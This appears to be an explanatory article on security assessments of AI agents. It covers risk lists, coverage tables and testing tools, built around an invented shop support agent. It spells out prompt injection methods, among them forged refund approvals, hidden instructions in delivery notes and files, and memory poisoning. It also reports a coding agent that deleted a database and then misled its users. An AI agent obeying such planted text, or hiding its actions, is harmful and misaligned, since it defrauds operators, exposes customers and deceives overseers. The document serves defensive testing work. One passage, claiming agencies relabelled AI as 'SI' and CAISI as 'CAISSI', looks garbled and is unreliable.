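# Security assessment of AI agents: risk coverage, evidence, and repeated testing for residual risk

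## What a security assessment of an AI agent does

A security assessment of an AI agent tests how well the agent's defences hold against a defined list of risks. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) together with the software, tools, permissions and data that let it act. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and move money. Assessors, who may work for the organisation that runs the agent or for an outside body, attack the agent under controlled conditions and record what it does. They report which risks they tested, which they left out and why, which attacks worked, and how much risk they think remains.

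Most of the published guidance is recent. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security, published a handbook for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), in July 2025. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, was still collecting advice. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI asked, among other things, how to assess the security of a particular agent.

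### The agent as a whole system

CAISI defines an agent system as one or more generative AI models combined with "scaffolding software", the surrounding program that gives a model tools and so lets it act. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, repeats this definition almost word for word but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. It also refers to CAISI by a new name, CAISSI.

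The scaffolding around the model matters to an assessor as much as the model does. The owner writes instructions that the software gives the model at the start of every task. Tools turn the model's output into actions in other programs, and permissions determine what those tools may access. Some agents also have a memory, which keeps text from one conversation to the next. Separate programs called filters screen the model's input or output.

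Changing any of these parts changes the agent's security, even if the model stays the same. A model that follows a forged instruction does little harm if its only tool is a search box, but a good deal if it can send payments. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP moved "excessive agency", which roughly means giving a system more power to act than its job needs, from sixth to third place in its 2026 list of language-model risks.

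### An example: the support agent

Take an invented agent that answers customer email for an online shop.

| Part | What the support agent has | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial language model that the shop rents from a provider | The provider decides when to update it |
| Instructions | The shop's refund policy, and a rule against revealing one customer's details to another | Only the model's tendency to comply |
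| Email | Reads the subject and body of customer email and sends a reply | The mail software sends replies only to the address that wrote in |
| Order lookup | Opens any order: items, price, name, address, and delivery notes that the customer typed | The agent can read orders but not change them; nothing limits whose order it opens |
| Refunds | Pays money back to the card that bought the order, with no employee's approval | The payment software rejects any refund above 100 dollars and any second refund on the same order |
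| Filter | A program that scans incoming email for signs of hostile instructions | It catches only what it recognises |
| Memory | None between conversations | There is no store to write to |
| Code and other agents | Runs no code and works with no other agent | There are no tools for either |

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a parcel arrived damaged. The shop's software combines its instructions, the email and the order record into one long text, which the model uses to generate its next step. CAISI explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agents generally receive trusted instructions and outside data in a single input like this. Nothing in that input reliably distinguishes the shop's instructions from text written by a stranger. If the email contains a passage that reads like a note from the shop's management approving a refund, the model may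 act on it.

Security researchers call such hostile text prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when it arrives in data such as an email or a web page. The support agent can receive it in two places, because customers also write the delivery notes in order records. *AI security testing*, an open guide from OWASP AI Exchange, gives a similar example. A support-desk ticket contains instructions in white letters on a white background, so an employee who opened it would notice nothing odd. The instructions direct the agent to fetch a database password and include it in the answer.

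A successful attacker could obtain a refund that the shop does not owe, or another customer's name and address. As the table shows, the two rules meant to prevent this differ in strength. The payment software enforces the 100-dollar cap by rejecting any larger sum, whatever the model produces. The privacy rule is only a sentence in the instructions, and the OWASP AI Exchange warns that such a control is not enforced against injection. It advises testers to bypass the model and send crafted requests directly to the software behind the tools, to find out which limits that software enforces.

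Inherent risk is the risk the agent would pose with no defences. A defence is anything that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful if it does, such as the filter or the refund cap. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the defences in place, including whatever the tests could not find.

### How an assessment differs from other checks

A capability benchmark measures how well an agent does legitimate work. The shop might learn that its agent handles 95 of 100 ordinary refund requests correctly, but none of those requests was an attempt to cheat. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore separates performance validation from security testing. It still calls for some ordinary requests in the security test, because an agent that refused every email would withstand every attack but be useless.

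Red-teaming, in which skilled people play the attacker, is closer to a security assessment. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* distinguishes conventional red teams, which try to gain access to a system, from AI red teams, which try to make a system act against its own constraints. In an open-ended exercise, the testers follow whatever lead looks promising. This is a good way to discover attacks nobody had thought of, and one working attack proves that a weakness exists. But if the team spent its whole week on forged refund approvals, its results don't show whether customer data is safe. Assessors use the same techniques to test a list of risks they fixed beforehand, and they have to account for every item on it, including those they never reached.

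An auditor of a management system examines the organisation. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework both provide structures for this, covering who is responsible for a system, how the organisation reviews its risks, and what records it keeps. The auditor can establish that the shop has a named owner for the support agent and reviews the agent every quarter. But only an attack on the agent can show whether a well-written email can extract a stranger's address.

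Live monitoring observes real attackers, so it can reveal methods that no assessor imagined, but only after somebody has used them and only if the monitor recognises them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat monitoring as a separate practice under detection, and place the red-teaming of controls under preparation. They also want operators to validate their monitors. An assessor can help by checking whether the test attacks raised an alert.

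A security assessment of an AI agent does not replace conventional penetration testing, the search for ordinary flaws in servers and code. For example, the shop's payment software could have a bug that lets anyone issue refunds without interacting with the model.

### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary software

Ordinary software testing assumes that the program behaves the same way each time and that the tester has a clear rule for telling right outputs from wrong ones (Zhou, 2026, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*). A function that adds sales tax meets both assumptions. But a language model may answer the same input differently on different runs, and the best definition of correct behaviour is often statistical.

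A single clean result is weak evidence that an AI agent is secure. If an email tricks a support agent one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Even with five independent tries, the chance that all of them fail is about 77% (0.95⁵). The OWASP AI Exchange therefore tells testers to run attacks repeatedly and report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

An agent can also change without its owner touching it. Model providers release new versions, and the documents an agent draws on change. Zhou points out that such changes can alter behaviour with no visible change in the host application's code. If the shop's provider updates the model on a Tuesday, Monday's test results describe a slightly different agent from the one now running, and the shop's own change log won't show the update.

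Attackers also respond to defences. CAISI measured how much this can matter using AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets hostile instructions while doing an ordinary task. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of October 2024 that had resisted the known attacks comparatively well. The strongest stock attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the success rate reached 81%. A test that used only the stock attacks would have made the agent look far safer than it was. The model is two years old, so neither figure is a guide to current agents.

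Criminals are putting in the same kind of effort. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to attack agents with indirect prompt injection. There is also a theoretical argument against relying on one round of testing. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

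### The order of an assessment

In a security assessment, assessors define the scope, list the risks, decide which ones apply, run tests, collect evidence and report their findings. The problems they find are then repaired and retested. The fullest published model for most of these steps is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, which has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the draft was still open for public comment, so some details may have changed.

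According to NeuralTrust, the team first plans the assessment by setting objectives, gathering the right skills and agreeing rules of engagement. For the support agent, the assessors would write down the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and keep them identical to those in production. They would want a copy of the shop with invented customers and a payment system that moves no real money. They would also decide which attackers to imitate, certainly including a customer with an email account but perhaps not an employee who can edit the order database. They need to settle whether misbehaviour without an attacker is in scope. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed, and they do not treat actions that result from prompt injection as the primary cause of such incidents. A team could easily test only for attacks,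 or only for misbehaviour without an attacker, and let readers assume it had covered both.

During reconnaissance, the testers learn what they can about the agent's design and defences, for instance by inferring the underlying model's family from how it refuses requests. An internal assessor can read the configuration instead, which saves time but doesn't show how much an outsider could have discovered.

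In surface mapping, the testers identify every point at which someone can reach or influence the system, then check those points against known lists of threats to produce a test plan. It makes sense to introduce the risk list at this stage, such as the Top 10 for Agentic Applications that OWASP (2025) released in December 2025, and decide which of its items apply. CAISI accepts that not every risk applies to every agent. The support agent, for example, keeps no memory between conversations, so an attacker cannot plant false memories in it for later. Assessors mark such a risk "not applicable" and give the reason. They use "not tested" for a risk that could arise but that nobody examined.

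The OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that each control works under normal conditions before the attacks begin, since otherwise a tester cannot distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. At the shop, a tester would openly request a $150 refund and confirm that the payment software rejects it. Exploitation then proceeds in cases, each made up of a legitimate task, an attack, and a condition that defines the attack's success. For example, the task might be to answer an email about a late parcel, and the attack might be a forged approval in that email. The attack succeeds if the payment log then shows a refund. The log is better evidence than the agent's reply, which may mention a refund that never happened or leave out one that did.

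The persistence phase tests whether a compromise can outlast the conversation by corrupting the agent's memory or tools, and whether an attacker can get the agent to take actions it should not be able to take. The support agent has no memory and no way to change its tools, so there is little to test on the first question. The second needs testing because the order lookup can open any customer's record.

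Assessing impact may change how the findings are ranked. A false refund costs the shop at most 100 dollars per order, and the attacker must have placed the order. The harm from a leak has no such limit, because each successful email could expose a different customer. Even if the refund attack worked in 10% of attempts and the leak in 2%, the shop might be right to fix the leak first.

Testers collect evidence throughout these phases, and the report depends on it. The OWASP AI Exchange asks them to report the steps that reproduce each finding, the rate at which it occurred, and the threat categories they did not test. It treats those gaps as findings too. This standard is demanding but sensible, because a reader who sees only successful and failed attacks will tend to assume that the untested categories are safe.

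Repair often means removing access. The shop could restrict the lookup tool to orders that belong to the person who wrote in, which would stop the leak even when the model follows an injected instruction. This applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task requires. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend it, as did the cyber agencies of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in May 2026. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) reports that the five countries' agencies also advised organisations to assume unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), which succeeded the 2025 handbook in November, describes wider repairs. It covers architecture, identity and access controls, runtime protection, supply chains and assurance testing, for single agents and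 groups of them.

The retest checks whether the repair worked. In the OWASP AI Exchange's sequence, the team calculates residual risk when it makes the repairs and retests afterwards, so the figure is provisional until the retest. In the remediation phase of OWASP's manual, as NeuralTrust describes it, the team also turns each successful attack into a regression test, an automatic check that runs again whenever the software changes. This check will catch an old vulnerability if it returns, but not an attacker who has reworded the email to get around the repair, so the retest needs new attacks as well as the old ones.

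## Choosing the risk list and measuring how much of it was tested

Assessors have to decide what they are assessing before they choose a list of risks. "The support agent" could mean the commercial model alone, the model with the shop's instructions, or the whole system, including the mail software, filter, order database and payment software. The choice changes the findings. Suppose a forged email leads the model to request a 500-dollar refund. A tester who looks only at the model's output records a successful attack, while a tester who watches the whole system sees the payment software reject the request. Looking only at the output can also miss a real problem. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmless-looking output can still lead to an insecure operation once the surrounding software acts on it.

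### Drawing the boundary

Lv and colleagues think the security boundary of an agent is currently poorly defined. An agent's risks come from how its prompts, tools, files, settings and defences interact, so a tester cannot find them by inspecting each part separately.

One way to draw the boundary is to follow the data, as *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does. This work-in-progress draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, defines input as any outside data that can enter the agent and change what it does. That includes typed messages, retrieved documents, tool results, messages from other agents, and the agent's own earlier output where it feeds the next step. Output includes replies, writes to memory, plans and tool calls.

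For the support agent, the inputs are the subject and body of each email, the order record, and the payment software's responses. The outputs are replies, order lookups and refund requests. Han and colleagues leave out random data from outside networks that testers can neither trace nor reproduce. This keeps the results repeatable, but a shop's inbox is full of such data. The assessors have to write emails to stand in for it, and the quality of their results depends on how closely those emails resemble real ones.

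When assessors set the boundary, they should also state whom they trust. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, distinguishes six kinds of actor: the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers of components, and the environment, which means whatever the agent reads as it works. At the shop, one customer can be both user and environment, since the same person sends the email and types the delivery note. If the scope statement treats customers as possibly hostile and suppliers as honest, a reader can tell that nobody tested for a supplier who hides instructions in a product name.

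### The ten risks on OWASP's agentic list

Once the boundary is fixed, the assessors need a list of what can go wrong inside it. For an agent, the natural choice is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, and a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it. The examples below come mainly from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead.

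| Code | Risk | In plain terms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's | An assistant summarising an email thread sends the thread and its attachments to an outsider |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | While clearing out old records, an agent deletes valid ones that an attacker has passed off as old |
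| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | A minor agent inherits a powerful access key and makes private code public |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component changes the agent's behaviour | A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub returns text that steers the agent into operations nobody wanted |
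| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, reads an attacker's web page and runs a script from it |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or working text distorts what it does later | Text planted in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini affects its answers weeks afterwards |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another | An attacker registers a fake agent, and the others send it their plans |
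| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A security agent raises a false alarm, and other agents shut down parts of the network |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent sounds sure | A finance employee approves a fraudulent payment after the agent calls it verified |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it |

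Cascading failures and rogue agents can occur without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, the false alarm may be a planted message or the model's mistake. The Replit agent invented the maintenance task that led it to delete the database. Chu's survey also includes gradual drift, in which long exposure to biased information shifts an agent's behaviour without any hostile message.

The shop's assessors can test for such failures with little effort by running several hundred ordinary emails through the test copy of the shop and counting the refunds and disclosures that nobody asked for. If the team skips this test, it should record that in the row for rogue agents, even if it has run many injection attacks.

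### What the other lists are for

OWASP's older list covers any application built on a language model, including a chatbot with no tools. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third, supply chain risks fourth, and data or model poisoning fifth. Unbounded consumption, meaning use of the model with no limit on cost, is sixth, and misinformation is seventh. The last three are exposure of hidden context, flaws in how an application stores and retrieves text for the model, and improper output handling, where other software relies on the model's output without checking it.

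The two OWASP lists classify risks differently. Prompt injection, on the older list, is a method of attack, and goal hijack, on the agentic list, is its result. A leaked home address, probably the worst thing that could happen at the shop, falls under sensitive information disclosure on the older list but has no category of its own on the agentic one, so an assessor would have to file it under goal hijack or privilege abuse. The agentic list also has no counterpart to unbounded consumption. A team that worked only from that list might never think to test whether someone could send the shop 10,000 very long emails and run up a large bill with its model provider.

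The ranking combines the experience of many organisations with very different systems, so it is little help in deciding how much testing each risk deserves in a particular one. For example, it can't settle whether a refund agent that opens any order needs more tests for injection or for misinformation. Constantin reports that the 2026 order is based one quarter on 6,639 recorded incidents and three quarters on practitioner consensus. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not make the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but incident counts cannot confirm it, because the explanation concerns incidents that never happened or never became public.

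MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, classifies attacks on AI systems in much finer detail. In Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, a technique is a method for achieving it, and a sub-technique is a variation on that method. ATLAS also includes defences and case studies. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and 84 by that November, according to Vectra AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a research phase that ended in April 2026, and a switch to monthly releases.

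Each ATLAS technique now has a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These labels help a tester decide where to begin more than a rank would. But ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so an agent that deletes a database on its own initiative has no obvious place in it.

NIST's taxonomy is mainly a vocabulary. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft that focuses on attacks against agentic systems. It sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. With terms like these, the shop's assessors could specify an attacker who wants private data, can only send email, and knows nothing about the filter, and a second team could then imitate the same attacker. NIST intends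 the terms to inform other standards and guides, but they may still change because the draft is open for comment until 18 December.

A top-ten list omits lower-ranked risks, and the OWASP lists also give little room to ordinary software flaws. For example, Lv and colleagues found one vulnerability in a coding agent where a login code was sent over an unencrypted connection, which an attacker could exploit without giving the agent any hostile text.

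An assessment can also leave out attacks within a category, which is harder to notice. Chu took three published attacks that OWASP's older list would label as prompt injection. One plants false documents in a knowledge base, another spreads a hostile instruction from agent to agent, and the third appends a computed string of characters to a request so that the model stops refusing. A defence against any one of them does little against the other two, so a test of one can hardly represent the whole category.

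### Four meanings of coverage

When assessors report that they "covered" goal hijack, they may mean one of four things. They may have run at least one test for that risk (risk coverage), tried each of the known ways to bring it about (technique coverage), or run a test through every place where outside text reaches the agent (entry-point coverage). Sometimes they mean that an attack succeeded.

A successful attack proves that the test could reach its target. A long run of failed attacks may not prove this, because each could have failed for a mundane reason, such as a test email that never reached the model. However, a successful attack doesn't measure the breadth of testing.

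Coverage figures depend heavily on what the assessors count. In its *MITRE ATLAS™ Coverage Map* (2026), the security vendor Gray Swan compares its own products with ATLAS. It claims direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics (93%) and 83% of key techniques, but says it covers only six of the 14 agentic techniques added to ATLAS in October 2025 (43%). The last figure matters most to a buyer who wants to protect an agent. To interpret the 83%, the buyer would also need to know who decided which techniques were key.

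The coverage table is where assessors can prevent this kind of confusion. In its basic form, it has one row per risk, with the tests run, the evidence, the result, and any reason for not testing. Suppose the shop's assessors ran 85 cases against goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse. The basic table would show 40, 30 and 15 cases, with no empty rows. The same 85 cases look different after the assessors split them by entry point:

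| Risk, and the form it takes at the shop | Email subject and body | Attachment | Delivery notes | Other tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack: the agent drops the customer's request and does what the attacker wants | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool misuse: the agent issues a refund the shop does not owe | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Privilege abuse: the agent opens a stranger's order and reveals it | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

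Risk coverage is 100%, because every row has tests. Entry-point coverage is 4 of 12 cells, and 80 of the 85 cases arrived by email.

The empty cells under delivery notes are the most worrying. The shop's filter scans incoming email but not order records, so hostile text in a delivery note reaches the model unscreened. If all 15 privilege-abuse cases were sent by email and failed, the filter may have blocked them, and the result doesn't show whether the same attacks would fail in a delivery note. An attacker could place a cheap order, put instructions in its delivery note, and then send a harmless email asking where the parcel is. The agent opens the order, reads the note, and may look up someone else's address and put it in the reply. The mail software would send that reply to the attacker, because it is designed to answer the address that wrote in.

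According to the shop's description, the agent reads only the subject and body of an email, but nobody has checked whether the mail software converts attachments to text and adds them to the body. The assessors could check in a few minutes by attaching a document with an unusual, harmless phrase and searching for that phrase in the text that reaches the model.

The last column covers product names, prices and messages from the payment software, none of which customers can write. If the scope statement treats suppliers and employees as honest, the assessors can replace the zeros in this column with that assumption as the reason for not testing. Otherwise those cells remain gaps in test coverage.

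Even a full grid could leave many attacks untested. One case is enough to fill a cell, and all 40 goal-hijack emails might be rewordings of the same forged note from management. An attacker can also combine two entry points, for instance by sending an email that refers to instructions in the delivery note. Four entry points make six such pairs. No team will test everything, but a table with entry points as columns shows how the tests were distributed, which a single percentage would hide.

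### Where research itself is thin

Assessors take many of their attacks and test sets from published research, so gaps in that research tend to become gaps in assessments. Chu's survey maps these gaps with its own grid. The rows are seven layers, from the model up: the model, planning, memory, tools, other agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance, which concerns logs and accountability. The four columns show how long after an attack is planted the harm occurs: within a single call to the model, later in the same session, in a later session through the agent's memory, or with no session limit. The last column covers triggers that an attacker hid in the model's weights during training, and agents that drifted without any trigger.

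Chu placed the 116 papers, published between 2021 and April 2026, in the resulting 28 cells, with some papers in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Attacks that work within a single call account for 63 placements, attacks across sessions for 21, and attacks with no session limit for 18. The 6 cells where the top three layers meet the two slowest columns have the thinnest coverage, with only 9 placements (6.3%). Seven cells contain no published defence, though three of them have documented attacks. Chu found no benchmark that tests for attacks in the two slowest columns.

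Chu did all the coding behind these counts, and no second coder checked it. Chu assigned ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster column, which would by itself make the thin region look thinner. Including 26 recent papers with few citations because they addressed neglected areas had the opposite effect. The search also left out hacker conference talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, where practical work on slow attacks might well appear. Chu reports that the region stays below 9% when the coding varies, and the finding about benchmarks doesn't depend on small differences in the counts. The further claim that the neglected threats are the most severe is a judgement, and the counts don't depend on it.

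An invented case in the survey shows why slow attacks are hard to test. A customer-support agent, similar to the shop's but with long-term memory, receives a complaint with a PDF attached. The PDF contains an instruction in tiny text to remember a rule about approving certain refunds. The agent answers the complaint normally. Six weeks later, in an unrelated conversation, it retrieves the rule and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each conversation's log looks routine when read on its own.

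The shop's agent has no such memory, but its order records keep delivery notes. A tester who sends an email, waits a minute for the result and deletes the test order will not see what happens when the agent opens a month-old order whose note contained an attack from the start. There are no benchmarks for agents with real memory, so assessors must write such tests themselves. A report based only on public test sets should mark slow attacks as not tested.

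### Finding entry points in the code

The shop's assessors could list the agent's entry points on a whiteboard because the agent is small. Larger agents have tens or hundreds of thousands of lines of code and many entry points. AgentLens, the system that Lv and colleagues published in November 2026, finds these entry points automatically and then attacks them.

AgentLens first builds a graph from the agent's source code and settings. The nodes are components such as tools, memory modules and interfaces to the model. The edges show which components call each other and where data and control pass between them. AgentLens then marks suspected weaknesses on the nodes. Some come from public databases of known vulnerabilities, and others from scanning the code with a separate set of instructions for each of OWASP's ten agentic risks. It also records the agent's defences, such as permission checks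 and approval steps, as conditions that an attack has to satisfy or get around.

Next it searches the graph for paths from an entry point that an attacker could control to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It discards paths that lie wholly inside longer ones. Where several paths share the same entry point, sensitive operation and weaknesses, it keeps one. If time is short, an auditor can rank the remaining paths with a score that rewards severe weaknesses and penalises length:

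priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Both quantities are scaled by the largest value among the paths. Lv and colleagues chose the weights by trial, and they tested every path in their experiments anyway.

Finally, a language model writes an attack for each path and places it inside a realistic task of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the task against the real agent with its defences on and checks whether a security violation occurred, and human experts make the final judgement.

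Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on five popular open-source coding agents. It produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent on average. Twelve of the 44 have received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Counting weaknesses alone would have been a poor measure of exposure, because Goose had 303 suspicious components but only 12 paths, while Aider had 60 components and 19 paths.

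One finding in Aider shows what following a path adds to reviewing each function separately. An attacker wrote a project's documentation file and included a link to an internal address. One function picked up the link and asked the user to confirm the visit, but didn't check where the link led. A second function then fetched the page, also without checking. A reviewer who looked at either function alone might have assumed that the other did the checking.

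The comparison with an earlier tool, AgentFuzz, supports the point that a failed attack may never have reached its target. In Aider, AgentFuzz traced 171 routes to 44 sensitive operations. After Lv and colleagues removed routes outside normal use, it generated 30 test messages, none of which reached a sensitive operation. AgentFuzz therefore found no vulnerabilities in Aider, where AgentLens confirmed eight. A coverage table listing "30 tests, no successful attacks" would have looked reassuring. Lv and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and acknowledge that the rival tools' settings may have influenced it, but whichever tool is better, these 30 messages did not test the sensitive operations.

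Lv and colleagues say they cannot tell how many vulnerabilities AgentLens missed in the five coding agents, because no independent list of the true vulnerabilities exists. In a test on 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15, a recall of 75%. With only 20 cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The underlying model's training data may also have included these vulnerabilities, although the same model on its own found at most two of them in each of three runs.

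Repeated runs on Aider found seven or eight vulnerabilities each time. Those runs all reused one graph, so they show that the attack-writing step is fairly stable, but not whether a second reading of the code would find the same entry points.

AgentLens also needs the source code, and Lv and colleagues warn that agents built for other work may have different tools and risks. The shop has the code for its own mail and order software, so it could use the same method without the tool, by following text from each place where a customer can enter it to every refund, lookup and reply. The shop can't see inside the model, so it can check that part of the path only by running the attack.

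### A common list or a threat model of one's own

The main advantage of a common list is that the organisation under assessment doesn't choose the questions. If the shop wrote its own list, it might forget delivery notes or leave them out because fixing them would be expensive, and a reader couldn't tell which. If the assessment uses OWASP's list of ten risks, readers can notice when one is missing. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) adds that, in the consultancy's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

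Common lists are also meant to allow comparisons between agents. Han and colleagues go furthest, with 55 fixed measures that they combine into security ratings. Each measure is a pass rate, the share of test cases that the agent handled safely, with a late response counted as a failure. But a pass rate depends on how hard the cases are. Two teams could both report 95% for resistance to indirect injection, one after trying obvious tricks and the other after a month of skilled work. Many of the 55 measures also concern things the support agent lacks, such as long-term memory and communication with other agents. A rating that included those measures would mostly reflect how simple the shop's agent is. Simplicity is a virtue, but a customer would learn very little from such a rating about whether an address in an order record is safe.

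The alternative is a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want from this particular system and how they could get it. Here the assessors start with the shop's money and its customers' data, then look for ways an attacker could reach them. They would quickly notice that the lookup tool opens any order and that notes bypass the filter. No public list contains either fact, because both are specific to this shop. CAISI did something similar when it added its own injection tasks to AgentDojo.

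NIST has also moved towards custom assessments, arguing that uses of AI vary too much for one fixed procedure. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST released in August, sets out a four-stage method for building a test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment puts the AI system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", the pieces of what the organisation wants to measure. At the shop, an Event might be a simulated day of email and a Block might be the rate of wrongful refunds. The draft covers performance and impact in general, so security would be one objective among several. Comments on it closed on 6 October.

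The weak point of any custom method is that an organisation setting its own objectives can, without any dishonesty, build an assessment it is likely to pass. The common list should therefore supply the minimum set of rows, each with a test or a stated reason for having none, and the threat model should supply the entry points and any further rows. AgentLens already works roughly like this, taking its risk categories from OWASP and its paths from the agent's own code. The lists have also become easier to combine, as the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says that the new edition of its list for language-model applications has expanded mappings to ATLAS, NIST's work and the agentic list.

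Assessors need to record the edition of each list they use. Number 6 on OWASP's list for language-model applications was excessive agency in 2025 and is unbounded consumption in 2026, so "risk 6" in an old report could easily mislead readers if the edition isn't given. ATLAS now changes monthly, and the percentage of its techniques tested becomes less meaningful as the total grows.

The support agent's table would have OWASP's ten rows, plus one for the leak of customer data and one for emails that run up the model bill. Someone comparing the shop's agent with a competitor's could use the ten OWASP rows. The shop's own engineers would probably learn more from the two added rows and the column for delivery notes.

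## When a risk is judged not applicable

When a row of the coverage table has no tests, the assessors have to give a reason. "Not applicable" is the most convenient one because it closes the row, and the next team probably won't reopen it. Assessors also give several other reasons, which look similar in a report but mean very different things.

### Six entries that look alike

| Entry | What it means | Example at the shop |
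|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The risk cannot arise in this agent as configured, and somebody has checked | Forged messages from other agents, because the support agent works with none |
| Not tested | The risk may be real, but nobody tried to bring it about | Hostile text in a month-old delivery note |
| Outside the agreed scope | The shop and the assessors agreed beforehand to leave it out | An employee who edits the order database |
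| Handled by a supplier | Another organisation runs the defence | Tampering with the commercial model's training data |
| Accepted | The shop knows about the risk and has decided to live with it | An occasional false refund of up to 100 dollars |
| Tested with no success | The assessors attacked, and no attack reached its goal | Goal hijack by email, if all 40 cases failed |

"Not applicable" means that there is nothing to defend against, whereas a risk that is out of scope or left to a supplier may still be present. A scope agreement records only what the shop asked the assessors to do, and a dishonest employee is just as dangerous if the agreement leaves employees out. A risk left to a supplier can also remain, because the supplier may defend its part badly.

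The shop decides whether to accept a risk, so a row marked "accepted" still needs a test result. The shop might accept false refunds after testers have measured how often they happen, or without any testing, which is riskier. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) describes residual risk as what an organisation must accept, transfer, ignore or manage in some other way, such as insurance. These are all responses to a real risk, so a row can't be both accepted and not applicable.

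The easiest mistake is probably to mark a risk "not applicable" because every test attack failed. After 40 forged emails fail, an engineer may write that goal hijack doesn't affect the agent, and next year's assessors may skip it. The risk still applies because the agent still reads email from strangers, and another forged email might succeed.

### What older standards require

Security standards have long let organisations leave out security measures if they explain why. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has an annex of controls (measures that change a risk). An organisation need not adopt them all, but it must write a "statement of applicability". The clause quoted in High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* requires this statement to include the controls the organisation needs, why it needs them, whether they are in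 place, and why it left out any control in the annex. SecAware blog's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022) describes the annex as a completeness test. Agent assessors can use OWASP's ten risks in the same way.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, requires a similar statement (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation works out which controls its risks call for, then compares them with an annex to see whether it missed any. It may justify excluding a control because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary or because no outside rule requires it. Designated managers must approve any residual risk the organisation accepts.

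Those grounds are better suited to excluding controls than risks. The shop may reasonably decide that it doesn't need a second email filter, but that doesn't make prompt injection not applicable. An attacker could also exploit delivery notes even if no regulation mentions them. Both clauses require only a justification, so someone could satisfy them with a plausible sentence without checking the system.

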